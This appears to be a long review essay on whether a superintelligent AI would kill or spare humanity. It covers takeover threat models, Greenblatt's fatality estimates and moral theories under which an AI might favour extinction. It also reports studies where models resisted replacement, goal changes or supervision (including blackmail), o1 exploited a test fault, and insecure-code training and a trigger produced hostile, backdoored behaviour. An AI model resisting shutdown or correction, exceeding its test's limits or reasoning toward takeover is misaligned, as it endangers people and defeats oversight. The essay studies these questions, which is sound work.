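Gans doubts that a superintelligence would think a war with humans was worth the trouble. Killing everyone might be difficult, and people would probably be more dangerous to the AI if it attacked them than if it left them alone.

In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc compares humans and AIs to nation-states, which often have conflicting goals but do not usually destroy one another. He was responding to Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, three philosophers who think there is a serious chance that developers will fail to give very powerful AI goals compatible with human values. In *AI Survival Stories: Responses to Critics*, they reply that deterrence helps to keep the peace between states, because each worries about the damage that others could do to it. Deterrence requires the two sides to be roughly comparable in power, and humanity might be unable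 to deter a vastly more powerful AI. The philosophers add that over the thousands of years they are considering, even nation-states might cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

This is a good answer to the idea that fear would restrain a superintelligence. Svarc's comparison is more useful for weaker AI systems, which people could still hurt. He also suggests that a state may place modest value on the welfare of people in other countries. France leaves Monaco alone because it would have to worry about how other countries reacted to an attack and because many French people would be horrified, not because it fears Monaco. An AI might have neither reason.

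How people treat AI systems could make conflict more or less likely. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that AIs would have more reason to seize power if people constantly destroyed and replaced them and took what they produced. The philosopher Will MacAskill, in a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin, proposes paying AIs for their work, training them to be very averse to risk, and building institutions that let humans make credible contracts with them.

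Aversion to risk could lead an AI to accept a deal instead of trying to take over. Suppose that the deal is worth 10 units, while a takeover attempt has a 20% chance of gaining 100 units and an 80% chance of gaining nothing. An AI that maximises its expected units will try to take over, because the attempt is worth 20 units on average. A cautious AI that values each outcome at the square root of the number of units will take the deal, because it values the deal at about 3.2 and the attempt at only 2. But even this AI will try to take over if the chance of success is above about 32%, and a superintelligence might be nearly certain to succeed.

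Even a dominant AI might want to stop people from building a rival superintelligence. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to kill everyone than to watch them closely enough to prevent this. The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the discussion of Soares's post that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person, because running them would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. Greater intelligence would make both killing people and guarding them easier, so it doesn't settle which the AI would choose.

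Having many superintelligences instead of one might help people or make things worse. Cappelen and colleagues describe a simple model in which it helps. Suppose any given AI has a 10% chance of caring about humans. With only one AI, humanity has a 10% chance of survival. With many AIs that bargain instead of fighting, the tenth that care about humans will control roughly a tenth of the resources and can use some of them to keep people alive. But the AIs might fight, and those that don't care about people might be able to kill them easily anyway. A commenter on Soares's post expects competing AIs to cooperate against humans, because colonial powers fought one another constantly and still conquered other peoples.

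### Whether space is big enough for both

Gans cites the physicist Max Tegmark's observation that more resources exist off the Earth than on it, and asks why a superintelligence would fight over so little.

Soares answers that the AI could mine both the asteroids and the Earth, and would mine the Earth whenever its resources were worth the effort of collecting them. It could also kill everyone without touching the planet by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), which would cause the Earth to freeze. *On Eating the Sun* notes that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of us, so an AI that left the Sun alone would have to travel a long way to find a comparable amount of mass.

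The AI could leave a gap in the sphere to let sunlight reach the Earth. Yudkowsky calculates that the AI would lose about 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output, less than one part in two billion. He compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune. Arnault would hardly notice the loss, but that doesn't mean he would send the money.

In the online discussion of *The Sun is big*, one reader objects that Arnault has given large sums to charity, and another puts the total at around $100 million. A third points out that people would be asking to keep sunlight they already have, which is a more sympathetic request than asking a rich man for a gift. Yudkowsky's essay stresses that the comparison makes only a narrow point, which is that Arnault's wealth lets him spend $77 easily but doesn't make him want to.

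Yudkowsky is right on the narrow point that the abundance of resources in space does not give an AI a reason to spare humanity, although it means the AI would give up little by doing so. An AI that wanted people to survive would not need a large solar system to keep them alive. Yudkowsky estimates that all human bodies together run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on the Earth, though growing food for them would take much more.

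He also needs to show that a superintelligence would want all the sunlight it could get, not just a few gigawatts. He argues that AI companies make more money from systems that persist with hard problems, and cites OpenAI's o1 model as an example. In a computer security test, the model had to break into a program that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. It found another fault, used it to start a new copy of the program and made that copy reveal the answer. This shows persistence in finding one answer to one problem, which does not imply that a more capable system would want unlimited energy. Still, if there were many superintelligences, one with such a goal could doom the Earth unless the others stopped it.

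### Whether slight concern would be enough

If an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing humanity, almost any reason to do so could be enough. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in reply to Soares. He guesses that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Sparing them would mainly slow the AI down, because industry growing at full speed would destroy the conditions people need to live. He expects keeping the Earth habitable to delay the AI by something closer to a month than a year.

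The earlier numerical example assumed a gain of 1% to 3%. If Christiano is right about how much an AI would give up by sparing humans, it might spare them even if it valued their survival only a billionth as much as everything else it could have.

Christiano thinks it is quite plausible that an AI would care that much. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he says most societies would spend far more than that on many goals, including protecting the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects most minds to have a messy mixture of preferences, and sees many ways an AI might come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it.

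Soares replied that his post was only about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. He thinks that making an AI care about us even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it good goals. But he accepts that an AI is moderately likely to care slightly about "something kinda like humans". He expects such an AI to replace us with an improved imitation, which he counts as killing us. He compares this to people who set out to preserve nature and then redesign it so that wild animals no longer suffer.

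Soares and Christiano disagree about how likely an AI is to care about people at all, though Soares does not challenge Christiano's estimate of how much an AI would give up by sparing them. They also disagree about whether people would welcome the form an AI's concern would take. An AI might want creatures like humans to exist, or it might want the humans who already exist to get what they want. Only the second kind of concern gives it a reason not to replace existing humans.

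Christiano thinks people have some of this second kind of concern for weaker creatures. Commenting on another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he imagines a weaker species discussing whether arriving humans will murder them all. One of the creatures says the humans would not benefit from murdering them and seem to care a tiny bit about being nice. Christiano doubts that humans trying to be kind would do something the creatures considered as bad as death.

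Soares is less sure that people simply help others get what they want. He thinks that if humans met an immature alien species, they would probably try to teach it the meaning of friendship. An AI with a slightly different idea of what is good for us might change us beyond recognition. Human conduct gives some support to both sides. People protect wild gorillas more or less as they are, but their liking for flat faces has also led them to breed dogs that struggle to breathe.

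In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online companion to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares warn against treating niceness as a single scale, since an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice. They expect that most slightly human-like preferences would not lead to even a slightly nice future for humanity. This is a reason to doubt that an AI with a little concern for humans would have the right kind of concern, but it doesn't show that the right kind is extremely rare.

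The AI's concern for people could also be too weak to save them. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagines an AI that would pay a dollar to keep you alive. If it was taking the Earth apart and a place in a space habitat cost more than a dollar, you would die. Christiano's argument depends on the AI being willing to pay the full cost of keeping people alive, even if that cost is a tiny share of its wealth.

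Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt, tries to combine these possibilities. Greenblatt supposes that AIs whose goals conflict with their developers' intentions have already taken over. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep humans alive, because they cared or because some other powerful being would reward them for it. But he thinks there is around a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The AIs might be impatient, or racing one another so fiercely that none would risk a delay. They might also neglect the task, as human organisations often neglect things that take little effort but have little to do with their main work. That leaves a chance of about 70% that a slight motive would exist and be enough to stop industrial growth from killing most people.

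Greenblatt then accounts for people who would die during the takeover and for AIs that actively wanted to harm humans. Overall, he guesses that an AI takeover would have a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would kill about half of all living people on average. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative. One reader who found the reasoning sensible put the chance that the AIs would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction much more likely.

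An AI that spared humans might still leave them much worse off. Greenblatt thinks an AI with very little concern for people might boil the oceans and keep humans in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, but that keeping people only as software might take about a trillionth. He counts being turned into software as death for people who would not accept it, even on reflection.

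Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They compare their book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend about to drink poison, even though a doctor might conceivably save him. Christiano also wants people to avoid an AI takeover, but he puts the chance that a takeover would kill billions at around 50%.

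Christiano thinks the most likely way for humanity to die after a takeover is in a conflict between powerful AIs, where developing a few days faster could win one side a much larger share of the resources. He also worries that weaker AIs might have to kill people to secure their position. A single superintelligence far ahead of every rival would have neither reason to kill. It would also not need human labour or have anything to fear from human resistance, so people's survival would depend mainly on whether it cared about them at all.

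## Whether a moral AI would spare humanity

An AI could care about doing right and still decide that the world would be better without people. Optimists who expect a superintelligence to discover moral truths and act on them usually assume that doing so would protect humanity. Pessimists often make the same assumption, because they treat giving an AI good values as the same task as making it safe for humans. Whether the assumption is correct depends on which moral theory the AI accepts.

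### One case under three moral theories

Suppose a superintelligence wants only to do what is right and can carry out any of three plans. It can let people carry on as they do now. It can give people 1% of the available resources, close the factory farms, and use the rest to run digital minds, beings made of software. Or it can kill everyone painlessly in their sleep and use all the resources to run digital minds.

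Total utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that leads to the largest sum of well-being, no matter whose it is. To apply it, we need some invented numbers. Say that humanity's well-being is worth 80 units, that the suffering of farm animals is worth −120, and that happy digital minds using all the resources would be worth 10,000. Nobody knows whether software can feel anything, so the table gives a total for each possibility:

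| Plan | Total if digital minds are happy | Total if they feel nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People carry on as now | −40 | −40 |
| People keep 1% of resources, without factory farms | 9,980 | 80 |
| Everyone dies, and digital minds use everything | 10,000 | 0 |

If digital minds are happy, total utilitarianism favours killing all humans. An AI could reach this conclusion without despising people, and while counting their happiness in full, because the resources that support 80 units of human well-being could support 100 units of digital well-being. Philosophers use the term "utility monster" for a being that gets far more well-being than others from the same resources.

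Uncertainty about whether digital minds feel anything gives people some protection. If the AI thinks digital minds are either happy or feel nothing, killing everyone beats sharing only if the probability that they are happy is above 80%. But if digital minds were ten times as good at turning resources into happiness, the threshold would fall to 8%.

Some philosophers who care about well-being deny that we have any reason to create happy beings just because they would be happy. On their view, digital minds that are never created don't miss anything, so the happiness they would have had can't justify killing people who already exist.

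The table includes farm animals, as Singer's widening of moral concern suggests it should. If digital minds feel nothing, a world without people (0) is better than the world as it is (−40), but a world with people but no factory farms (80) is better than both. A superintelligence that could kill everyone could presumably close the farms instead, so counting animals gives it a reason to restrain people rather than exterminate them.

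Wild animals make this less reassuring. There are roughly 10^19 insects. If each had a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, together they would count for more than a thousand times as much as all humans. An AI that reasoned this way might decide what to do with the Earth mainly by whether insects' lives are good or bad, and give human survival little weight.

A theory based on rights would still forbid the third plan if the digital minds were worth ten million units instead of 10,000. Killing people without their consent wrongs them, and other beings' happiness doesn't cancel that wrong.

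Even so, a rights theory may have exceptions. Some of its defenders think a large enough benefit can justify breaking almost any rule, and a superintelligence might create enormous benefits. Most also allow killing in self-defence. If an AI had rights, it might claim self-defence against people trying to switch it off. It would still have to show that killing them was necessary, which would be difficult for a being that could disarm them instead.

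An AI could also end humanity without killing anyone. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, because every life contains suffering. An AI that agreed with him might refuse to kill anyone but prevent all births, and humanity would die out in little more than a century. To rule this out, a moral theory has to protect people's freedom to have children as well as their lives.

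### Utilitarians at AI companies

The conflict between impartial morality and human survival also matters for the people who build AI, since they help choose its values. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) argues that utilitarian thinking at AI companies endangers humanity. Utilitarians are impartial between species, so they would have to favour AIs over people if AIs could be much happier.

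He distinguishes utilitarians from accelerationists, who regard more intelligent machines as humanity's rightful successors because they would be fitter to survive. David Krueger, an AI researcher, similarly told a Canadian parliamentary committee that some people in the industry want AI to replace humanity and see this as the natural next step in evolution, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

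Hendrycks cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI would be morally superior, and about 5% because they think it would be fitter to survive. Hendrycks considers utilitarians the greater danger, partly because of these estimates, though they come from a single researcher, and partly because utilitarians can present their view as compassion and discuss it openly.

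Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but he worries about what they would do if they had to choose. For example, the public might vote to keep humans in control of every part of society, while some employees believe that AIs with utilitarian values would govern better. Those employees might release AIs capable of taking over and accept some risk of extinction for the sake of a happier universe.

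Hendrycks's evidence that they would do this is weaker. He lists personal and professional ties between AI company staff and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Such ties don't show how anyone would act in that situation. He also quotes writers who are sympathetic to control by AI, but he acknowledges that one of them, Tom Davidson, was comparing it with a single human ruling the world.

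A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, recommended the essay as well informed. Some readers disagreed, and their best reply was that utilitarians themselves have strong reasons to oppose an AI takeover. An AI whose goals had gone wrong would pursue something arbitrary rather than well-being. Nobody knows whether AIs can be happy, or whether they would experience more suffering than pleasure.

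Utilitarians can also point out that they would give up little by keeping people alive. Hendrycks discusses a proposal by Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. In the table, this plan achieves 99.8% of the best possible total and is much better than extermination if digital minds turn out to feel nothing.

Hendrycks replies that nobody can control the future so precisely, and that we may have to choose between guaranteeing human survival and pursuing the most well-being. This is a serious problem for the compromise. Without the shared plan, and if animals aren't counted, a utilitarian AI would compare 80 units of well-being with a chance of 10,000. It would kill everyone if it thought digital minds had more than a 0.8% chance of being happy.

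One forum reader complained that Hendrycks treats impartiality as wrong because he dislikes what it implies. Impartiality also implied that slave owners should free their slaves, which they would have disliked too. The reader is right that a moral theory can be true and unwelcome. But slave owners had to stop wronging other people, whereas here people would have to accept being killed.

Hendrycks makes the political argument that, even if utilitarianism is true, a few employees have no right to gamble with everyone's lives on the basis of a theory that most people reject.

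He suggests that AIs should follow something closer to ordinary morality, and offers a theory called Eigenism, which gives more weight to the well-being of those one is more closely connected to. A parent may therefore care more about their own child than about a stranger. Forum readers objected that people often feel closer to others of their own race or nation, so the theory might excuse prejudice. It could also backfire if an AI applied it from its own point of view, because its closest connections might be to its own copies. The theory would protect people only if the AI had close ties to them or used human connections as its standard.

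### Whether people should resist

Dung writes in a footnote that if a morally good superintelligence decided to end humanity because extinction really was good, "we probably ought not to resist it." This follows if everyone has a duty not to obstruct what is morally best.

Many people reject that duty. If a surgeon came to take a healthy visitor's organs to save five patients, most of us think the visitor would be entitled to fight back, even if five lives are worth more than one. People might likewise be entitled to defend themselves and their children against an AI that would make the universe happier. *The Human Prejudice*, an essay by the philosopher Bernard Williams, considers wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. Williams thought the question for us would then be which side we were on.

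Others would take the AI's conclusion as evidence that its moral theory was wrong. They are more confident that killing eight billion people who want to live is wrong than they are in any theory that approves of it.

Dung could answer that he is only describing what we should do if extinction *is* good. That is a fair defence of the footnote, but people would have no reliable way to check whether extinction is good. An AI that wanted their land for paperclip factories would have good reason to offer the same moral argument as an AI that sincerely believed it. If people always gave way when a superior mind had a convincing case, either AI could wipe them out.

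### Giving an AI values of its own

Developers might avoid these theories by training an AI to have a good character. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested this approach in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* to find out whether the traits that would help an AI flourish, if an AI can flourish, also make it more dangerous.

They used a method called constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites draft answers according to a written list of principles, and developers then train a model on the improved answers. They wrote three lists:

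- The Virtuous constitution draws on Aristotle's ethics. It tells the AI to judge instructions instead of simply obeying them, to respect itself, and to refuse to degrade itself.
- The Subordinate constitution draws on Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave". Humans set the AI's goals, and it regards obedience and dependence as good for it.
- The Generic constitution asks the AI to be helpful and harmless.

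The researchers then asked the models whether they would endorse 779 statements on topics like gaining power, escaping human monitoring and becoming more intelligent. They counted an answer as risky if the attitude behind it would make a very powerful AI harder to control. They also used HarmBench, a test of whether models go along with harmful requests, such as those for help with cybercrime or misinformation.

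After training on the Virtuous constitution, the small model Mistral-7B gave risky answers to 53.5% of the statements, compared with 37.1% for Generic and 15.4% for Subordinate. The order was reversed on HarmBench, where the Virtuous model gave harmful responses 9.6% of the time, the Generic model 15.8% and the Subordinate model 22.5%. Another experiment started with a Generic model that gave risky answers 32.3% of the time. Training it on 1,000 more examples raised this to 52.9% when the examples followed the Virtuous constitution and lowered it to 14.6% when they followed the Subordinate one.

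Models may not act the way they describe themselves, so the researchers also gave two larger models, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral-Large, office jobs in simulated companies. In some scenarios, the model learned from emails that the company planned to replace it, change its goals or supervise it more closely, and the researchers recorded how often it acted against the plan. In others, an employer ordered it to authorise something that the company's expert considered illegal or unsafe. The control models were trained to be helpful but without a constitution.

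| Measure | Model | Control | Virtuous | Subordinate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky answers | Qwen3.5 | 49.8% | 49.7% | 29.1% |
| Risky answers | Mistral-Large | 60.3% | 51.1% | 35.6% |
| Acted against a decision | Qwen3.5 | 54.3% | 51.2% | 29.3% |
| Acted against a decision | Mistral-Large | 51.6% | 42.5% | 20.2% |
| Authorised a harmful act | Qwen3.5 | 17.5% | 8.5% | 63.0% |
| Authorised a harmful act | Mistral-Large | 78.2% | 63.3% | 82.9% |

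The table gives evidence that training a model to obey makes it easier to misuse, especially for Qwen3.5. In one scenario, a drug company told the model to release a drug without investigating signs that it might seriously harm about 3% of patients. The Subordinate model authorised the release 85% of the time. Del Pinal and colleagues explain that an AI trained to defer to people even against its own judgement will also defer to people with bad intentions.

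The evidence that virtue makes an AI dangerous is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the table, the Virtuous models never scored higher than the controls on the two measures of risk to human control, so most of the difference between the Virtuous and Subordinate models comes from subordination lowering the risk. A separate test on Qwen3.5 was an exception. In that test, a user pressed the model over several turns to give up something such as computing power or its freedom to act without approval. The Virtuous model's resistance averaged 5.95 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.83 for the control and 3.85 for the Subordinate model.

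The measures also count some fairly innocent behaviour as risky, such as wanting to be more creative or emailing managers to ask them to reconsider, although the measure that includes such emails also includes blackmail. The Virtuous constitution tells the AI to think for itself, so some resistance is no surprise. But the researchers also trained a Qwen3.5 model with one-line instructions such as "Be virtuous", and it acted against decisions 43.7% of the time, less than the full Virtuous model but much more than the Subordinate one. Virtue training did not reliably prevent harm either, as the Virtuous Qwen3.5 model still released the drug 48.3% of the time.

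Del Pinal and colleagues say they measured autonomy and potential for control, not a wish to hurt anyone. A virtuous superintelligence might let people flourish, perhaps only in areas it considered suitable for them. People would then depend on its judgement much as gorillas depend on ours. Their experiments were small and tested current models, so the results can't show how a superintelligence would behave.

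### Which moral views would protect people

The idea that greater intelligence would lead an AI to reject harming humans finds the most support in moral theories that give every person a right to life that no benefit to others can override. On Kant's view, for instance, people deserve respect because they can reason and choose, and they would still deserve it if a better reasoner existed. Such a theory would also have to protect human freedom, or the AI could let people live but control everything else in their lives.

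Under moral theories that give weight to animals' interests, much of what people do is wrong, but an AI would rarely have to kill people if it could stop the harm in another way. Under total utilitarianism, an AI should spare people only as long as nothing else would produce more well-being from the same resources. An AI that applied total utilitarianism more consistently could therefore be more dangerous to people.

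Philosophers in another tradition, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes, treat morality as a set of rules that people accept because they can all help or hurt one another. Under such rules, a superintelligence that had nothing to gain from humans and nothing to fear from them might owe them nothing. Whether it harmed them would then depend on its self-interest, as it would for an AI without any morality.

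Even if there are moral truths and knowing them motivates an agent to follow them, whether a superintelligence would be safe therefore depends on which moral theory is true. Philosophers are far from agreeing on that. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, theories based on duties, consequences and virtue each had the support of roughly a third of respondents.

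## Whether more capable AI systems behave better

Language models vary widely in ability, so researchers can compare how stronger and weaker ones behave. None of them is superintelligent, but if intelligence tends to make a mind good, some sign of that might already appear as models improve.

### What each view predicts

People who expect a more intelligent mind to have more moral insight should predict that more capable models will know more about morality and also act better, even if nobody trains them to. If, as Railton hypothesizes, moral and general learning depend on each other, it should also be hard to make a capable model behave badly without damaging its other abilities.

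Defenders of the orthogonality thesis also expect moral competence to rise with capability, because a model that gets better at predicting what people write will get better at predicting what they call wrong. But they expect the model's conduct to depend on what its training rewarded. Those who hope an AI would spare us out of self-interest should expect a capable model to cooperate only when cooperation serves its interests.

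Everyone expects a more capable model to do better on an ethics exam, so only evidence about how models behave, not good exam results, can show which of these views is right.

Even that evidence is hard to interpret, because developers usually give their strongest models the most safety training. If the strongest models behave best, either their ability or the extra training could be the reason. Myers and Everett, who found in experiments that people infer good motives from a machine's intelligence, attribute the better moral agreement of today's stronger models largely to deliberate safety work. They add that a highly capable model without such training does not show the same agreement. Their explanation is plausible, but their studies were about people's beliefs and did not test it.

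Training could also distort the comparison in the other direction. Developers train their strongest models heavily to finish long tasks, and a model that learns to finish by any means may behave worse for reasons unrelated to its intelligence.

### Agreement with human moral judgements

The largest comparisons of models' moral judgements use the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, a self-driving car could not avoid an accident, and participants chose who should die. The scenarios varied nine factors, such as the number of people, their ages, and whether they were crossing legally.

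Researchers give each factor a score for how much it changes the chance of being spared. People's score for species is about 0.6, so being human rather than a pet raises the chance by about 60 percentage points. The nine scores make up a profile, and researchers measure the distance between a model's profile and the human one. A model that differed from people by 0.3 on every factor would have a distance of 0.9.

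*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models this way. Among models with published sizes, larger ones tended to be closer to people (a rank correlation of −0.54 between size and distance). The versions of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were at distances of 0.7 to 0.8, while most of the smaller versions were at 1.1 to 1.6.

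Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters. The distance between models' and people's judgments fell roughly in proportion to size raised to the power −0.10. A tenfold increase in size cuts the distance by about 21%, and halving it takes a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, though the difference was smaller for large models. Takemoto's fitted equation implies that reasoning brings a model with one billion parameters about 30% closer and one with 100 billion about 9% closer.

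Takemoto tried to separate the effect of size from improvements in training by accounting for each model's release date, which made no detectable difference. This is a weak test, because 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, and a developer can train two models differently in the same month. Takemoto also preferred models that developers had tuned to follow instructions, since untuned ones often gave unusable answers. He accepts that isolating the effect of size would take controlled experiments.

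Ahmad and Takemoto's results hint that training matters a lot. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was at a distance of 0.8 from people, while the same-sized version of the newer Llama 3.1 was at 1.6. In Takemoto's trend, it takes a thousandfold difference in size to change the distance that much. In Ahmad and Takemoto's study, GPT-4 was also closer to people than its successor, GPT-4o.

A model whose choices are closer to people's is not necessarily more moral. People in the Moral Machine experiment tended to spare those who had high social status or were physically fit. GPT-4 slightly favoured overweight people, which made its choices less like people's. It also saved the larger group almost every time, while people did so less consistently, and a utilitarian might call that an improvement on human judgement.

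At most, these studies measure moral competence, because the models only said whom a car should spare.

### Reasoning and cooperation in 2025

Economic games come closer to measuring behavior, because a model's choice affects what it and the other players receive. In a public goods game, each player can keep points or put them into a shared pot, which grows before the players split it equally. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their points and still taking a share of the pot.

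Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had models play as one of four players with 100 points each. The pot doubled, so a player who contributed 100 points got back only 50 of them. If all four contributed, each ended up with 200. The researchers also used a prisoner's dilemma, in which giving your points to a partner doubles them. They ran each game 100 times per model, comparing ordinary models with models from the same company that reason before answering:

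| Ordinary model and reasoning model | Cooperation in public goods game | Cooperation in prisoner's dilemma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% and 20% | 95% and 16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% and 2% | 96% and 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% and 0% | 3% and 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without and with extended thinking | 99% and 93% | 100% and 96% |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, though by widely varying amounts. OpenAI's o1 was also less likely than GPT-4o to give up points to punish someone who had taken points from another player (59% against 98%).

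These pairs differ in training as well as in reasoning. Li and Shirado's other experiment controls for training better, because it left GPT-4o unchanged and only made it think in more steps. With 15 steps, its rate of cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96% to 33%. It also cooperated much less when asked to reflect on its first answer and respond again. The model behaved more selfishly after thinking longer, which is the opposite of what a simple version of the moral insight argument predicts.

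However, GPT-4o wrote the list of steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The extra steps may therefore have influenced what the model valued as well as helping it to think. A model might also recognise a famous economics exercise and give the textbook answer, which is to keep the points, and doing so harmed no one.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a longer game of 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and could choose whether to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. The prompts did not tell the models what to aim for.

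Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model, contributed 18.7 tokens per round on average, about the same as the people in an earlier study (18.3). OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed 5.4. Its copies often justified keeping their tokens as the way to maximise their own payoff. Each copy's choice made sense on its own, but together these choices left them earning less per round than the copies of Llama did (39.8 tokens against 46.8).

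More reasoning did not always reduce cooperation. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, contributed 9.3 tokens at its lowest reasoning setting, 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. This trend doesn't fit the idea that reasoning itself makes a model selfish, but it may not be real, because the highest setting had only one run.

In Li and Shirado's repeated games, o1 earned more than the GPT-4o players in its group by free-riding on their contributions. Groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. An AI can therefore be better than the others in its group at achieving its goals and still make everyone worse off, including copies of itself.

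### Whether later models repeat the result

Low cooperation is still common in newer models, but it no longer depends on whether they are reasoning models. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games. When a game was played only once, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

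The prompts told each model to maximise its own points, so a model that defected was doing as it was told, and the result shows little about what it would do if left to choose. The models cooperated more under rules that rewarded cooperation. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the average rose from 0.07 to 0.59 when the same players met repeatedly, and to 0.80 when they could agree on payments that depended on how each of them acted.

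*CoopEval* fits the prediction based on self-interest, and so does *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), an October study of Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2. The three models cooperated about 91% of the time with partners who played generously, but only 18% with partners who tried to exploit them. But a fair-minded person might do the same, so this pattern alone doesn't show whether a model cares about its partner.

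The last round of a game is a better test, because a player who defects then can't be punished later. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) ran 25 models through 38 games and told them in advance how many rounds there would be. In the ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in the first round, more than half the time through the ninth, and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth round, compared with 10–20% for people in similar experiments. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round.

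Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour shows the weakness of restraint based on self-interest. For nine rounds, it would have been hard to distinguish from a partner that valued cooperation in itself. Affonso thinks the Claude models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but he allows that they may simply tend not to reason backwards from the end of the game.

Overall cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of the difference than its size, generation or whether it reasoned. Over successive releases, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% among OpenAI's smaller models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% among Google's Flash models. Both companies' models became more capable during that time, so rising capability alone cannot explain the opposite trends.

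Some evidence supports the optimists here too. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time, compared with about 40% for its smaller ones, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cooperated far more than the smaller GPT-5 Mini and Nano. Larger models may be better at learning cooperative norms from human writing, as Affonso suggests, or their developers may have trained them differently. The comparison is also imperfect, because the strongest models faced only fixed strategies and played each combination once, whereas most of the smaller ones also played against other models.

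These rates are doubtful evidence of a model's character, because they may depend heavily on how the game is worded and designed. Li and Shirado found that Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 96% of their prisoner's dilemmas. In Affonso's ten-round games, the same model cooperated at most 18.5% of the time in any round. Li and Shirado's prompt described the cooperative choice as giving points to a partner, while Affonso labelled the options with arbitrary letters. The games also differed in their payoffs and length.

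How much a model remembers may also matter. In one game from *The Memory Curse* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round and 25% of the time when it could see 80. Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost every time in both cases.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) removes the conflict of interest by letting agents help one another without losing anything themselves. Across eight models, general ability did not predict how well the group did. Groups of OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50% of the best possible result, while groups of the more capable o3 reached only 17%. Group results alone do not show why a group did badly, but the agents' private notes suggest that the reasons differed between models. Agents running o3 often wrote about leverage and bargaining, whereas those running GPT-4.1-mini rarely chose to withhold help and did badly because they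 were not competent enough.

### Changing a model's conduct by training

Another approach is to change the training of one capable model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered coding requests with insecure code and did not warn the user. The examples contained nothing about people's worth or AI's place in the world. Yet when asked open questions on unrelated subjects, the model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

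Insecure code alone was not enough to cause this. In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the trained model did not turn hostile in other contexts. What the model learned seems to have depended on whether the answers in the examples looked like a betrayal of the user.

Whether the model's abilities stayed intact matters for Railton's hypothesis. The model could still write fluent answers and argue a point, so the training had not simply broken it. But this doesn't show that its abilities were undamaged, since a model can still write well after becoming worse at mathematics. The 20% figure doesn't show it either, because Betley and colleagues left incoherent answers out of their count.

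Another experiment gives stronger evidence that a model's conduct can change separately from its ability. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared in the request. The model then gave hostile answers to other questions when the trigger was present and mostly behaved normally without it. The same model, with the same knowledge, could therefore behave well or badly depending on a short piece of text, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a capable model's moral knowledge would control what it does.

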